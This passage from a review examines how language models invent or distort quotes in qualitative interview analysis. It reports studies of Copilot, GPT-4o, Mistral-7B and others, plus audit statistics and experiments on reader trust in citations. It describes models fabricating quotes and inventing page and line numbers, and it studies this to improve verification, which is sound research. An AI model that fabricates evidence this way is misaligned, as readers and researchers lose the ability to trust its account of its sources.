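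| Add a second quote | Nurse B had looked at other jobs, but Nurse A was not thinking of leaving: "I did look at other jobs, once." | The same claim, with "Not leaving, no" from Nurse A as well |

Narrowing the claim works whenever the quote establishes something relevant, but it can discard a point that the transcript supports elsewhere, so it is usually better to search for more evidence first. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang and colleagues found sufficient passages for 87 to 98% of the claims on which they tried such a search, depending on the model. Goo and colleagues, however, report that most of the claims that deserved a flag had no better source among the passages provided. These results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues started with short quotes that often left out nearby evidence, while Goo and colleagues had already checked each claim against a whole passage. Interview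 quotes are usually short, so a search has a good chance of helping.

Any new quote must also pass the verbatim check and the support test, because a search by shared words can return a passage that contradicts the claim. To reduce the risk of rationalisation, the prompt should ask for both supporting and contradicting passages. For "nurses considered leaving", a search for both would return Nurse A's denial in segment 4, which is a reason to narrow the claim.

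No segment connects Nurse B's interest in other jobs with the rota, so no quote can support "because of the rota". An analyst who suspects a connection can present it as an interpretation, without quotation marks, or ask Nurse B.

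## Fabrication rates measured in qualitative research

Researchers who checked models' quotes against real interviews, focus groups and social media posts have found that anywhere from none to more than half of the quotes were false. The studies used different models, material, prompts and definitions of a false quote, so their rates aren't directly comparable. They do give some idea of when models invent quotes, and of how little it proves to find no false quotes in a small check.

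### Phantom posts

Deiner, Honcharov and colleagues (2024) report an early count of fabricated quotes in *Large Language Models Can Enable Inductive Thematic Analysis*. They put 768 Twitter posts from 2020 about vaccines and public figures, which team members had already analysed by hand, into a single prompt. The prompt asked GPT-4, Claude Instant and Claude 2 for five themes, each with a title, a definition and example posts. Each model did this twice, for a total of 60 examples. Of these, 47 were identical to posts in the data and 11 were nearly identical, with changes such as a missing full stop or an added number. The other two, which the researchers called phantom posts, resembled nothing in the data. Claude Instant produced both, one in each run.

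A rate of 2 in 60 is low for models of that period, but the conditions were favourable. The posts were short, the whole collection fitted in the context window, and each run needed only ten examples.

In GPT-4's first run, which the paper prints, all ten examples were exact copies, but they had other problems. All ten have post numbers between 6 and 101, although the data ran to 768. To illustrate a theme about harm to public health, GPT-4 chose a post that criticises a tennis player's views on vaccines and equal prize money but doesn't mention public health. Two experts rated the themes from this run as reasonable or very reasonable, but they didn't rate how well the examples fit the themes.

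### Copilot and five published datasets

The highest rate comes from Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*. They searched for health studies with both a thematic analysis and its underlying data published before 2022, and found five. In September 2024 they uploaded each dataset to Microsoft Copilot with one long prompt to read and code the data, group the codes, refine and name four to eight themes, and report on all this within 800 words, with quotes and the number of participants behind each theme.

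The researchers then searched the data for every quote, first whole and then by key words and three-word phrases. They called a quote modified if some words had changed but the message hadn't, and fabricated if all or part of it was not in the data. They checked the quotes in the five human-written papers the same way.

| | Human-written papers | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes checked | 127 | 58 |
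| Verbatim | 79.1% | 36.0% |
| Modified | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| Fabricated | 14.8% | 57.5% |

The numbers of quotes are the published averages per dataset multiplied by five, and the percentages are averages of the five datasets' rates. One passage in the paper mistakenly presents the standard deviations from the results table as fabrication rates, so it gives different figures: 44.5% for Copilot and 20.5% for the human researchers.

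The rates varied widely across the five datasets, with a standard deviation of 44.5 points. On a dataset about older workers in health care, all 14 of Copilot's quotes were accurate. On one about parents with traits of borderline personality disorder, it fabricated seven of its eight quotes and modified the other. A conventional 95% confidence interval around the average of the five rates would run from about 2% to above 100%. The study shows that Copilot could fail badly, but five datasets are too few to estimate how often it would. Jowsey and colleagues ran the prompt three times on each dataset but assessed only the first output, so the variation between runs is unknown.

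One quote that Copilot fabricated, supposedly from interviews about health policy after Brexit, begins "Workforce immigration is identified as an existential issue". People rarely talk like that, and it reads like an analyst's summary put in quotation marks. The researchers suspected that it merged several statements, but they couldn't find those statements.

Some of the quotes classed as modified were more seriously wrong than that term suggests. A document in one dataset described a 2014 study in New Zealand that compared four kinds of food label and found that traffic-light labels communicated nutritional content best. Copilot's version left out the study and said that the traffic-light system was best. Most of the remaining words are genuine, but the quote now presents one experiment's finding as a general fact.

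Copilot also took most or all of its themes and quotes from the first two or three pages of each dataset, and some datasets ran to more than 150 pages. One possible reason is that the uploads exceeded the context window, but Jowsey and colleagues did not test this. Whatever the cause, the prompt had told Copilot to provide quotes from participants for every theme, and this did not stop it from inventing them. (The prompt did not say that the quotes had to be verbatim.)

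### Did the human researchers invent quotes too?

The 14.8% fabrication rate for human-written papers is probably too high. Jowsey and colleagues counted a quote as fabricated if they could not find it, but only 15 of the 54 interviews used in the paper on older workers had been released, so they counted every genuine quote from the other 39 as fabricated. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the figure considerably, but they don't give a corrected one.

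The published statistics allow a rough correction of the human average. Only two of the five papers seem to have had untraceable quotes. If the other three had none, a mean of 14.8% and a standard deviation of 20.5 points imply rates of about 41% and 33% for those two. It isn't clear which rate belongs to the paper with the missing interviews, but leaving that paper out would lower the average to about 8% or 10%.

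The rest comes from one paper, about health workers in India during the pandemic. Its authors did not answer a request for clarification. They may have merged several statements into one, as the researchers suspected in one case, or quoted from a different version of the transcripts. They had also altered some traceable quotes. For instance, one worker's published list of precautions includes "cleaning used masks", which is not in the transcript excerpt. Quotes reported by people therefore need checking too, but on this evidence Copilot's were far worse.

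### The same interviews, one at a time

In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, Stefano De Paoli argues that Copilot failed because of the way Jowsey and colleagues used it. The paper mostly answers objections in principle to machine analysis, but it also reports a new analysis of the parenting dataset, which covers 12 parents and 21 practitioners who work with such parents. In December 2025, De Paoli had GPT-4o code one interview at a time and return a name, a description and a quote for each code. This produced 273 codes. He then used further prompts to merge the duplicates and group the codes into themes.

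De Paoli then looked for 21 of the 273 quotes in the transcripts and traced all of them. None of Copilot's eight quotes from the same data had been verbatim, and the difference is far too large to be chance.

The paper describes all 21 quotes as verbatim, but this is too generous. In four of them GPT-4o had left words out, so at most 17 would pass a check for one continuous string. The paper prints one of the four. A practitioner had complained that the service wanted parents to attend group therapy but offered "never any childcare or school holidays or whatever", and had gone on to call this a basic thing that "we need to be able to provide". GPT-4o joined the two ends:

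> there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide

GPT-4o's version has no ellipsis to show the gap. Read literally, the new sentence means that the service doesn't need to provide childcare, which is the opposite of the practitioner's point. De Paoli regards the cut as the kind of tightening that guides to academic writing recommend, and notes that the human authors had trimmed the same passage. Their version, however, kept the complaint intact. An elided match would accept GPT-4o's version if it included the ellipsis, but without one the software has no marker for where to split the quote.

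Another pair of quotes is harder to judge. A practitioner suggested that parents might benefit from a mindfulness or skills course. In the published paper the quote begins "I feel on one hand they would need a way", while GPT-4o's version begins at "They would need a way" and has an "ehm" before "calms down the nervous system" that the published one lacks. The table that compares them doesn't show the transcript, so readers can't confirm which is exact. A model seems unlikely to add an "ehm" of its own, so the human authors probably removed it.

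The reanalysis is good evidence that a different procedure can avoid most of Copilot's failures. It can't show which part of the procedure was responsible, because so much changed at once:

| | Copilot study | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Copilot, September 2024 | GPT-4o, December 2025 |
| Access | Chat interface | Programming interface |
| Input | The whole dataset | One interview at a time |
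| Task | Every phase of the analysis in one prompt | Separate prompts for coding, merging and themes |
| Quotes requested | Quotes to support each theme | One quote for each code |
| Output | A report of up to 800 words | JSON records |
| Temperature | Not set by the researchers | Zero for the initial coding |

De Paoli credits the smaller input, the separate steps and the use of prompts refined over several rounds in earlier projects. The smaller input is a plausible explanation because Copilot rarely got past the first pages. But the study doesn't test these changes separately, and it doesn't isolate the effect of quote anchoring, since both prompts included a request for quotes. If anything, the comparison suggests that asking for a quote is not enough when the rest of the procedure is poor.

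The reanalysis used a claim-first order, in which GPT-4o wrote the name and description of each code before its quote, and the sample still contained no fabrications.

### Invented page and line numbers

Giving a model one interview at a time doesn't always work either. *Reflecting on LLM Support in Reflexive Thematic Analysis* (Vikan, Aryan and colleagues, 2025) used a single 9,262-word interview with an operating-room nurse, taken from a study the researchers had already published. Reflexive thematic analysis treats the researcher's own perspective as part of the method. To protect the nurse's privacy, the researchers ran Mistral-7B, a small open model, on their own computer. They tried seven versions of a prompting strategy between November 2024 and January 2025.

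When the researchers asked the model for direct quotes, it made some up and supplied page and line numbers for them. Some of the false quotes had nothing to do with the themes they were meant to illustrate. The researchers don't say how many quotes were false, so the study doesn't provide a fabrication rate. They eventually removed the request for quotes from their prompts because the answers had contributed so little.

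The page and line numbers are the most worrying detail, because a precise reference makes a quote look as if somebody has checked it. The reference is no evidence that the quote exists unless somebody looks it up. A model can copy line numbers only if they appear in the text it receives, as segment IDs do.

The model's size may explain much of the failure. Language mattered too, since the responses became more credible after the team translated the original interview from Norwegian into English. Vikan and colleagues also advise researchers to get technical help to make sure a model's responses draw on the whole document. That is sensible for anyone running a model locally, because even a single interview can exceed the context window.

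### A study that required quotes, IDs and JSON

*Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (Hill, Dahil and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the procedure that quote anchoring calls for. It used a two-hour focus group in which seven people with long-term health conditions discussed a proposed AI tool to support physical activity. The rules required a verbatim quote and a segment ID for every code, prohibited coding the researchers' own speech, and specified JSON output. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT (a set of prompts that runs on ChatGPT) each produced an inductive analysis in October 2025.

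A researcher then compared every cited segment with the transcript and with its code:

| | ChatGPT-5 | QualiGPT | Claude 4 Sonnet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments cited | 34 | 55 | 79 | 168 |
| Full match | 31 | 45 | 71 | 147 |
| Partial match | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| No match | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Researcher's speech coded | 1 | 5 | 8 | 14 |

Hill and colleagues report a strict hallucination rate of 1.2%, which counts only the segments with no match, and a comprehensive error rate of 12.4%, which counts everything except full matches. (Both are averages of the three systems' rates.)

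Neither figure counts only invented quotes. The strict rate also includes genuine quotes that don't support their code, so the number of invented quotes could be from zero to two. The researchers say most partial matches were borderline cases or differences of interpretation.

Two thirds of the errors, 14 of 21, came from coding the researchers' speech. The transcript clearly labelled that speech and the rules excluded it, but all three systems coded some of it. Hill and colleagues were reluctant to delete it from the transcript because the participants' answers might lose their meaning. A speaker check would have rejected all 14 errors without deleting anything, leaving 7 errors among 154 segments, or about 4.5%.

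The low strict rate is encouraging, but the study can't show that the rules produced it, because every system worked under them. Beck and colleagues cite both error rates in a paper that recommends verbatim quotes as traceable evidence. The recommendation is reasonable because quotes let people find errors, but these figures don't show whether requiring quotes also prevents them. The researchers also didn't report checking the human analysts' quotes, so there is no human rate to compare with the 12.4%.

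A low rate of false quotes also does not show how much a model missed. In a separate test, the systems applied ten ready-made codes to the same transcript and found only 30% of the passages that an expert panel had coded. The two human analysts found 34%. The systems' decisions agreed with the panel's 93.5% of the time, but a coder who never applied any code would have agreed about 92% of the time, because the panel had applied the average code to only 7.8% of segments.

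### Quotes beside codes that make no sense

*Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (2026) describes another attempt to guard against hallucination with quotes. GPT-4o analysed a focus group of four medical students and had to give a definition, a brief rationale and an example quote for each code. The researchers removed the facilitator's speech before the analysis, which ruled out the most common error in the previous study.

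GPT-4o generated 137 codes. Two of the researchers judged that 43 agreed with codes from the human analysis, 36 were reasonable alternatives, and 58 (42%) were unreasonable because they lacked support in the text or were illogical. Some of the model's rationales were eloquent but did not describe the excerpt. The researchers don't report how many quotes were false, so the 42% is not a fabrication rate. But it shows that requiring a quote for each code doesn't stop a model from producing codes the text doesn't support.

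An earlier version of the procedure had another stage, in which GPT-4o grouped similar codes, updated the definitions and inserted a representative quote for each group. During that stage, codes became separated from their source, and the model rephrased the source text or paired codes with new examples that made no sense. The researchers dropped the stage and evaluated the initial codes, which were still attached to their excerpts. Software could have prevented part of the problem by copying each quote unchanged, so that the model only had to move the codes.

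### What a small audit can establish

Several of the reassuring results rest on a few dozen quotes. If a model's true error rate is p and its errors are independent, the probability of finding no errors in n quotes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound. For 21 quotes it is 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or about 13%.

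| Audit with no errors of the kind counted | Quotes or segments | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot on the older-workers dataset | 14 | 19% |
| GPT-4o on the parenting dataset | 21 | 13% |
| ChatGPT-5 on the focus group | 34 | 8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet on the focus group | 79 | 4% |
| An audit designed to show a rate below 5% | 59 | 5% |
| An audit designed to show a rate below 1% | 299 | 1% |

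De Paoli's sample is therefore compatible with about 35 invented quotes among the 273, though there may well have been none. The sample had 4 omissions in 21, so the 95% confidence interval for the omission rate is about 5% to 42%.

The audits in the focus-group study are also too small to rank the systems. QualiGPT had two unmatched segments out of 55, a rate with a confidence interval of 0.4% to 12.5%. That interval overlaps heavily with the one for ChatGPT-5, which had no unmatched segments out of 34.

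Even these bounds are optimistic, because errors often aren't independent. A truncated file or a badly designed prompt can spoil a whole batch of quotes. Copilot's 14 quotes from the older-workers dataset were all accurate, which gives an upper bound of 19% on its fabrication rate, but seven of its eight quotes from the parenting dataset were fabricated. An audit should therefore draw its quotes from many interviews and several runs, rather than from a single output.

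Software can check whether every quote exists, so it makes more sense to use sampling to check whether the quotes support the claims. If all 59 claims in a random sample are adequately supported by their quotes, the analyst can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the rest are unsupported, provided that errors don't cluster.

### Testing the requirement by itself

None of these studies varies only the quote requirement or only the schema. Yu and colleagues changed their prompt to require verbatim quotes in a fixed structure. Two researchers checked whether each quote appeared in the source, and the team excluded any they couldn't verify. The number of quotes excluded before and after the change would have been useful, but the paper reports neither. Teams that check every quote could report how many they exclude with almost no extra work.

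Other recent studies have suitable designs but address different questions. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) gave five models the same prompt, codebook and JSON format, so it compares models rather than requirements. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the model constant and varied the prompt and the number of runs. GPT-4.1 scored 60 interviews with maths teachers on four themes under eight conditions. Each condition used a basic or refined prompt, included or omitted explicit reasoning steps, and took the result from one run or a majority vote over ten.

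Tang and colleagues' reasoning steps are relevant because they start with evidence. The model had to identify text relevant to the theme, compare it with the theme's definition, and assess the strength of the evidence before giving a score. With the refined prompt and a single run, adding these steps raised the share of interviews in which all four scores matched those of human experts from 33% to 47%, or from about 20 interviews to 28. With the basic prompt, the share went from 28% to 27%, and agreement corrected for chance fell from 0.43 to 0.36. Looking for evidence first may therefore help only when the model has a clear account of what counts as evidence. However, the study tested the four steps only together, and it measured agreement on scores, not whether any quote was false.

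A direct test would use the same model, transcripts and settings throughout and change a single instruction. The effect of the schema is fairly simple to test. Both prompts would require a verbatim quote and a segment ID for every claim, but one would ask for prose and the other for JSON. Software would then count the quotes that did not match the transcripts.

Testing the quote requirement is harder, because a model that isn't asked for quotes may not produce any to count. Researchers would instead have to compare the claims, using reviewers who didn't know which prompt had produced each claim to check whether the transcript supported it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unsupported claims from 5% to 1%, they would need about 280 claims from each prompt, and more if the errors clustered. That sample is several times larger than those in the audits described above, but a few dozen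 interviews could supply enough claims.

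## Selective quoting, lost context and readers' trust

A report on the nurses' ward can mislead even if every quote is genuine and fully supports its claim. A model might write this line in a summary of staffing problems:

> Nurse A was tired: "I was tired." (segment 4)

The quote shows that the claim is true, but Nurse A's full answer was "Not leaving, no. I was tired, but my team kept me going." The short quote leaves out the denial and the qualification. In a report about why staff leave, readers will probably take the tiredness as a sign that Nurse A might go.

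Quoting only one speaker can mislead in the same way. "One nurse looked at other jobs" is accurate, but without Nurse A's denial it misrepresents the ward. Quoting only Nurse A would also mislead, by suggesting that nobody had looked elsewhere.

### Errors that leave nothing to check

A required quote helps expose a false statement because a reader can compare the two. The verbatim check and the support test don't detect omissions, however, because both start from the output and look for its evidence in the source. To find an omission, someone has to start from the source and look for what is missing from the output.

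In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, De Paoli used a model to reanalyse parenting interviews and compared its themes with eleven from the published study. Two of the eleven had no counterpart among the model's themes. One was the impact of trauma, which the human authors had found among both parents and practitioners. The model had analysed the two groups separately, and a theme about trauma appeared when De Paoli ran them together. Checking the quotes from the separate runs couldn't have revealed the missing theme. The omission was visible only because people had already analysed the same interviews.

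### Checked quotes under careless summaries

Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis*, used GPT-4o on 167 interviews about diabetes care at 12 American community health centres. At half of the centres, the combined transcripts were too long for the model's context window, so software retrieved excerpts with embeddings similar to each question's and gave the model only those. The model answered in three to five points, each with a one-sentence summary and a quote, and a script checked that every quote appeared in the transcripts. The researchers say requiring a quote for each statement reduced hallucinations, but they give no figures.

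They also compared the output with manual coding of six interviews on four codes. Even when the model picked the same quote as the researcher, its summary often overlooked the context or treated one person's remark as a description of the whole centre. A strict support test might catch the overgeneralisation, because the claim is broader than the quote. It is less likely to catch the neglected context, since a judge that sees only the quote doesn't have that context either.

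The model also handled absent topics badly. Some codes, such as remote work, were irrelevant at certain centres, and the human coder noted why there was nothing to report. The software still retrieved loosely related excerpts, and the model wrote about them as if they were relevant. The lower similarity threshold may have made this worse. The researchers had reduced it from 0.4 to 0.3 because some questions returned no results, although that is sometimes the correct outcome.

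Ronaghi and colleagues describe faulty summaries but don't say how many they found. They found the summaries useful for locating quotes but didn't rely on them heavily, and they often went back to the transcripts. They still considered the method worthwhile because they estimated that coding everything by hand would have taken one person 93 weeks.

### Reading each part separately

A model that reads a long interview in one go may miss ideas in the middle. Splitting the interview into chunks helps, but if the model sees its earlier conclusions while reading each new chunk, it may keep finding the same things. In *Parallel LLM Reasoning for Bias-Resilient, Robust Conceptual Abstraction*, Adeseye, Isoaho and Adeseye (2026) tested a remedy in which the model analyses each chunk independently and software then merges the results.

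They used 82 interviews about the privacy risks of bringing game-like features into workplaces. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently and then agreed on a reference set of themes. Six models analysed the same transcripts whole, in chunks one after another, and in parallel chunks. The omission rate is the share of reference themes that a model missed:

omission = 1 − (reference themes found / all reference themes)

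These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Whole transcript | Chunks in sequence | Chunks in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1B | 36.8% | 23.5% | 5.9% |
| Qwen-4B | 27.4% | 16.8% | 4.3% |
| LLaMA-8B | 24.1% | 14.9% | 3.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 22.8% | 13.6% | 3.7% |

Processing transcripts in parallel chunks reduced omissions by about 84% compared with processing them whole. The reduction was almost the same for every model, which is surprising given how much they differ in size. Agreement between the models' themes and the reference set (κ = 0.88) was also slightly higher than the two researchers' agreement with each other about which themes were present (κ = 0.84).

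A model can omit few themes and still miss most of the evidence, because one relevant passage can be enough to produce a theme. In the focus-group study by Hill and colleagues, the models missed most of the passages that experts had coded.

Adeseye and colleagues also measured the share of concepts that came from early chunks, for example the first 20%. With parallel chunks, it fell from 51% to 9% for the smallest model and from 36% to 7% for ChatGPT. They present this as less bias. But if relevant ideas occur evenly throughout an interview, the first 20% should supply about 20% of them, so the method may have neglected the openings. (Interviews often start with introductions, which would be an innocent explanation.)

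The other main results are weaker evidence. Traceability is the share of themes with at least *k* quotes from at least *m* different transcripts, though the paper doesn't give either value. It rose from 41% to 95% for the smallest model and from 63% to 96% for ChatGPT. Unsupported claims fell from 34% to 3% for the smallest model and from 9% to 2% for ChatGPT.

These gains are partly built into the method. Before merging the results, software discards claims whose embeddings are too different from those of their quotes. The researchers then count a claim as supported if it has a valid location and its similarity to its quotes exceeds 0.75. The merging step also requires each theme to draw on several documents, and the traceability score is higher for themes that do. The filter works as designed, but a person checking the claims might find fewer than 97% of them supported, especially since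 embeddings often fail to distinguish a statement from its negation.

The omission result isn't circular in this way, because people chose the reference themes. But it comes from a single set of interviews, and five of the six models had eight billion parameters or fewer.

### Looking for what is missing

The simplest precaution is to ask the same questions of every interview, and of every part of a long one. Software can then count the quotes by interview and by position. This count would have shown that Copilot relied on the first pages of each dataset. Chunks should break between speakers' turns and overlap a little. Otherwise, the question about the rota could end up in one chunk and its answer, "It changed twice in March", in the next.

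**Counts of participants.** Each theme should state how many people it draws on. Adeseye and colleagues calculate a theme's coverage by dividing the number of documents that support it by the total number. For interviews, the count should also separate the positions people took:

| Position on leaving | Participants | Segment |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at other jobs | 1 of 2 (Nurse B) | 5 |
| Ruled out leaving | 1 of 2 (Nurse A) | 4 |
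| Did not say | 0 of 2 | None |

Counting people is better than counting quotes, because one talkative participant can supply ten quotes. In a larger study, many people would fall into the last row, often because nobody asked them, so their silence shouldn't count as disagreement.

Requiring a minimum number of participants per theme prevents a model from building a theme on one remark, but it also removes any view that only one person holds, which may be the most important finding in the study. Analysts could keep such views in a separate list.

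Ronaghi and colleagues noticed that their model favoured positive accounts and underreported problems, so they paired each question with one about barriers, much as qualitative researchers look for "deviant cases" that don't fit an emerging pattern. They also found that the model followed the examples in a question too closely, so they asked those questions both with and without examples. The final set had 177 sub-questions for 19 codes, not counting these variants. The paper doesn't report how much evidence the extra questions added.

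**Surrounding turns.** If the transcript has segment IDs, software can display the whole turn, the question before it and the turn after it beside every quote. Anyone who saw "I was tired" this way would also see "Not leaving, no". This adds almost no work, but it doesn't help if a participant retracts a statement twenty minutes later.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shows readers what an answer leaves out. A model extracts claims from a set of scientific papers in advance. When someone asks a question, the tool compares the relevant claims with those in the answer and lists any that are missing. The list can't include claims that the model failed to extract.

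Martin-Boyle and colleagues had 26 scientists revise text written by a language model, once with PaperTrail and once with an interface that showed ordinary source passages. The scientists trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they didn't change its text significantly more, as measured by edit distance. The researchers attribute this to time pressure and the effort of using so much extra information. Apparently, readers can know that something may be missing and still leave the text unchanged.

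### Do citations make readers too trusting?

Quotes protect readers only if somebody checks them. If readers take a quote as a sign that someone else has already checked it, they may trust a bad analysis more than they would have without the quote. The experiments on this question used links to web pages, which take more effort to check than a quote printed under a claim.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Everyone saw the same wording, but only some participants saw references. References raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, a statistically significant but very small effect. For some answers, the researchers replaced one reference with a broken or irrelevant link. This lowered trust by 0.02 points, which was not significant.

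Li and Aral conclude that even invalid references increase trust. Their evidence is somewhat weaker than this conclusion, because the other references in each altered answer were still valid and participants had to click the right link to notice the problem. The margin of error also allows for a drop of about 0.05 points, roughly half of what references had added. The experiment varied the links but not the accuracy of the answers, so it doesn't show whether references make people believe false answers.

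Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect readers' trust. They had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The citations were either search results for the answer or links taken at random from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five.

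In the statistical model, a relevant citation added 0.39 points to trust, and making it random took away 0.27. Random citations therefore raised trust only about a third as much as relevant ones. The paper says that even random citations increased trust, but it doesn't report a direct test of the remaining 0.13 points. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

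The clearer finding is that participants seldom checked citations. They moved the mouse over one, which revealed its address, for 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, perhaps because they were already doubtful. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) observed something similar among 20 people using Copilot in a web browser, in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*. Citations made Copilot's answers seem more trustworthy, but participants felt no need to check them.

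An answer with sources may deserve the extra trust people give it, so what matters is whether sources help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes the same experiment as large and preregistered, so it is substantial evidence in favour of sources. However, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites evidence that people who verified sources were better at judging when to rely on an answer but still relied on some wrong ones.

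*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to checking an interview analysis. It gave 162 people 15 answers that a model had supposedly extracted from three science articles, about 30% of them wrong. One group could consult the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a BM25 search. The third saw an explanation of whether the answer was right. The model that had produced the answers also wrote these explanations, but the instructions described it as a different AI.

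| Supporting material | Time per answer | Judged correctly | Accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 40% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. If 30% of answers are wrong and people catch a share *d* of them, the share judged correctly minus the share accepted equals 0.3 × (2*d* − 1). The differences in overall accuracy were not significant, but people who read the model's explanation missed far more errors. This is a reason for interview studies to show readers the source text instead of the model's rationale for a code.

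The paragraphs worked less well for answers that summarised several parts of an article. Accuracy on those answers was highest with the full text, but the difference from the paragraphs was not statistically significant. Themes also summarise several parts of a text. The paragraphs came from a separate search, so they could contradict the answer. A quote that the model picked to support its own claim is less likely to contradict it, which is another reason to show the surrounding turns.

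### The objection that no quote check can answer

Some researchers would reject a model's analysis even if it had no false quotes, unsupported claims or omissions. In an open letter with more than 400 signatories, Jowsey, Braun, Clarke, Lupton and Fine argue that qualitative research "should remain a distinctly human practice". In the passages De Paoli quotes, they say that generative AI simulates intelligence and can't make meaning. They also argue that only a person can do reflexive analysis, and that AI is therefore inappropriate in every phase, including the first round of coding.

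The objection is strongest for reflexive thematic analysis, which relies on the researcher's own perspective. Nurse A's "but my team kept me going" could be an expression of gratitude or a warning that the ward is relying on goodwill. An analyst might choose a reading by considering the rest of the interview, the tone of voice and their own experience of hospital work, and would then explain how they reached it. A verbatim check can confirm that Nurse A spoke the words but not that anyone understood them, and there is no correct theme to compare the result with.

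De Paoli replies that the letter's question is the wrong one. Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of how they perform. De Paoli likewise asks whether a person working with a model can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. Nobody can directly observe understanding in other people either, so he thinks we should judge the output by accepted standards. He regards claims that a model could never do this work as philosophical assumptions, and he wants critics to test them. He doesn't claim that the model would have done a better job than the parenting study's researchers.

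This is a good reply to the claim that a model's analysis must be worthless. It is less convincing as a defence of reflexive analysis by machine, because that method requires the researcher's own reflection, even if a model produces similar results. De Paoli's evidence of similarity is also preliminary, since he matched the themes himself from their labels and some of their descriptions. The letter's argument about meaning, though, seems much weaker for descriptive tasks, such as listing which participants mentioned pay.

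The dispute over initial coding is harder to settle, because coding determines which passages researchers look at again. De Paoli found 20 of the model's 273 quotes in the published parenting article, which contains about 60 quotes. A researcher who worked only from the model's list would have missed roughly two thirds of the quotes that the human authors printed. This shows that researchers who delegate coding to a model also delegate much of the selection. It doesn't show that the model chose badly, since another human coder would also have missed some of the printed quotes.

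Ronaghi and colleagues tried to leave the interpretation to people. They used the model to organise material and find passages, and decided in advance which steps people had to do themselves so that they would still know the data. This answers part of the objection, but it depends on researchers continuing to read the transcripts, and saving the time this takes was a main reason for using a model.

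## Comparison with other grounding methods

Grounding methods tie a model's output to identified source material. Quote anchoring and retrieval with citations are two examples. Analysts also use checks that don't link claims to passages, such as running a model several times and accepting the answers it repeats. These methods catch different errors, and some cost far more than others.

### Retrieval with document citations

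In retrieval-augmented generation, software can number the documents it finds so that the model can cite them. *VeriCite* (2025), for instance, uses a prompt that requires at least one citation in every sentence. Retrieval lets a model draw on collections far larger than its context window, and readers can easily spot a citation to an irrelevant document. To check a claim, though, they still have to find the evidence inside the document, so a citation to "Ward interview" helps little if the transcript runs to 10,000 words.

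Searching for source documents takes extra computation and can return irrelevant ones. In *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, Irankhah and Ramachandran (2026) searched 553 million documents with several queries per question and had language models judge the relevance of the results. The system's official set precision was 0.455, so fewer than half of the documents it returned were relevant.

A document can be relevant to a question and still contain no passage that a reader could check. Search software usually ranks documents by how well they match the question overall, so it can return one that discusses the topic at length without stating the needed fact. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) found this problem when they prepared two sets of questions for a test of citations in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*. They discarded about 850 examples because the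 documents did not state the supporting evidence directly. Many of those documents gave only general background.

In the test itself, two small open models had to follow each claim with a document ID and a verbatim passage. The researchers scored the documents and passages separately, using F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. These are the results for two sets of questions:

| Method | Biomedical: document | Biomedical: passage | Expert questions: document | Expert questions: passage |
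|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 58.1 | 6.2 | 56.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, forced to copy from the document | 43.4 | 17.4 | 65.8 | 27.2 |
| Answer first, then search for evidence | 47.4 | 16.8 | 82.5 | 32.7 |

In the second row, which matters most for quote anchoring, constrained decoding made every passage verbatim, but most of the quoted text still didn't match the reference evidence. The scores probably exaggerate the problem, because a different passage that supported the claim equally well would count as a miss. Document position also mattered, with 82% of the biomedical citations going to the first two of five documents. An interview analyst who puts several transcripts in one prompt should therefore vary their order.

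### Three products and 300 documents

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, compared three products on the kind of document search a reporter might do. Their collection of 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers covered the legal battle over banning TikTok in the United States. They wrote five queries, from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a narrow one about testimony in particular court cases. They ran each query with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except in ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100. One researcher checked all 40 responses sentence by sentence.

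| Tool | How it handles documents | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | Retrieves passages and cites them | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| ChatGPT | Retrieves passages | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Gemini | Reads every document in the prompt | 6 of 15 (40%) |

(The paper's results section swaps the totals for ChatGPT and Gemini. The counts here follow its methods section, and they fit the number of errors it reports per faulty response.)

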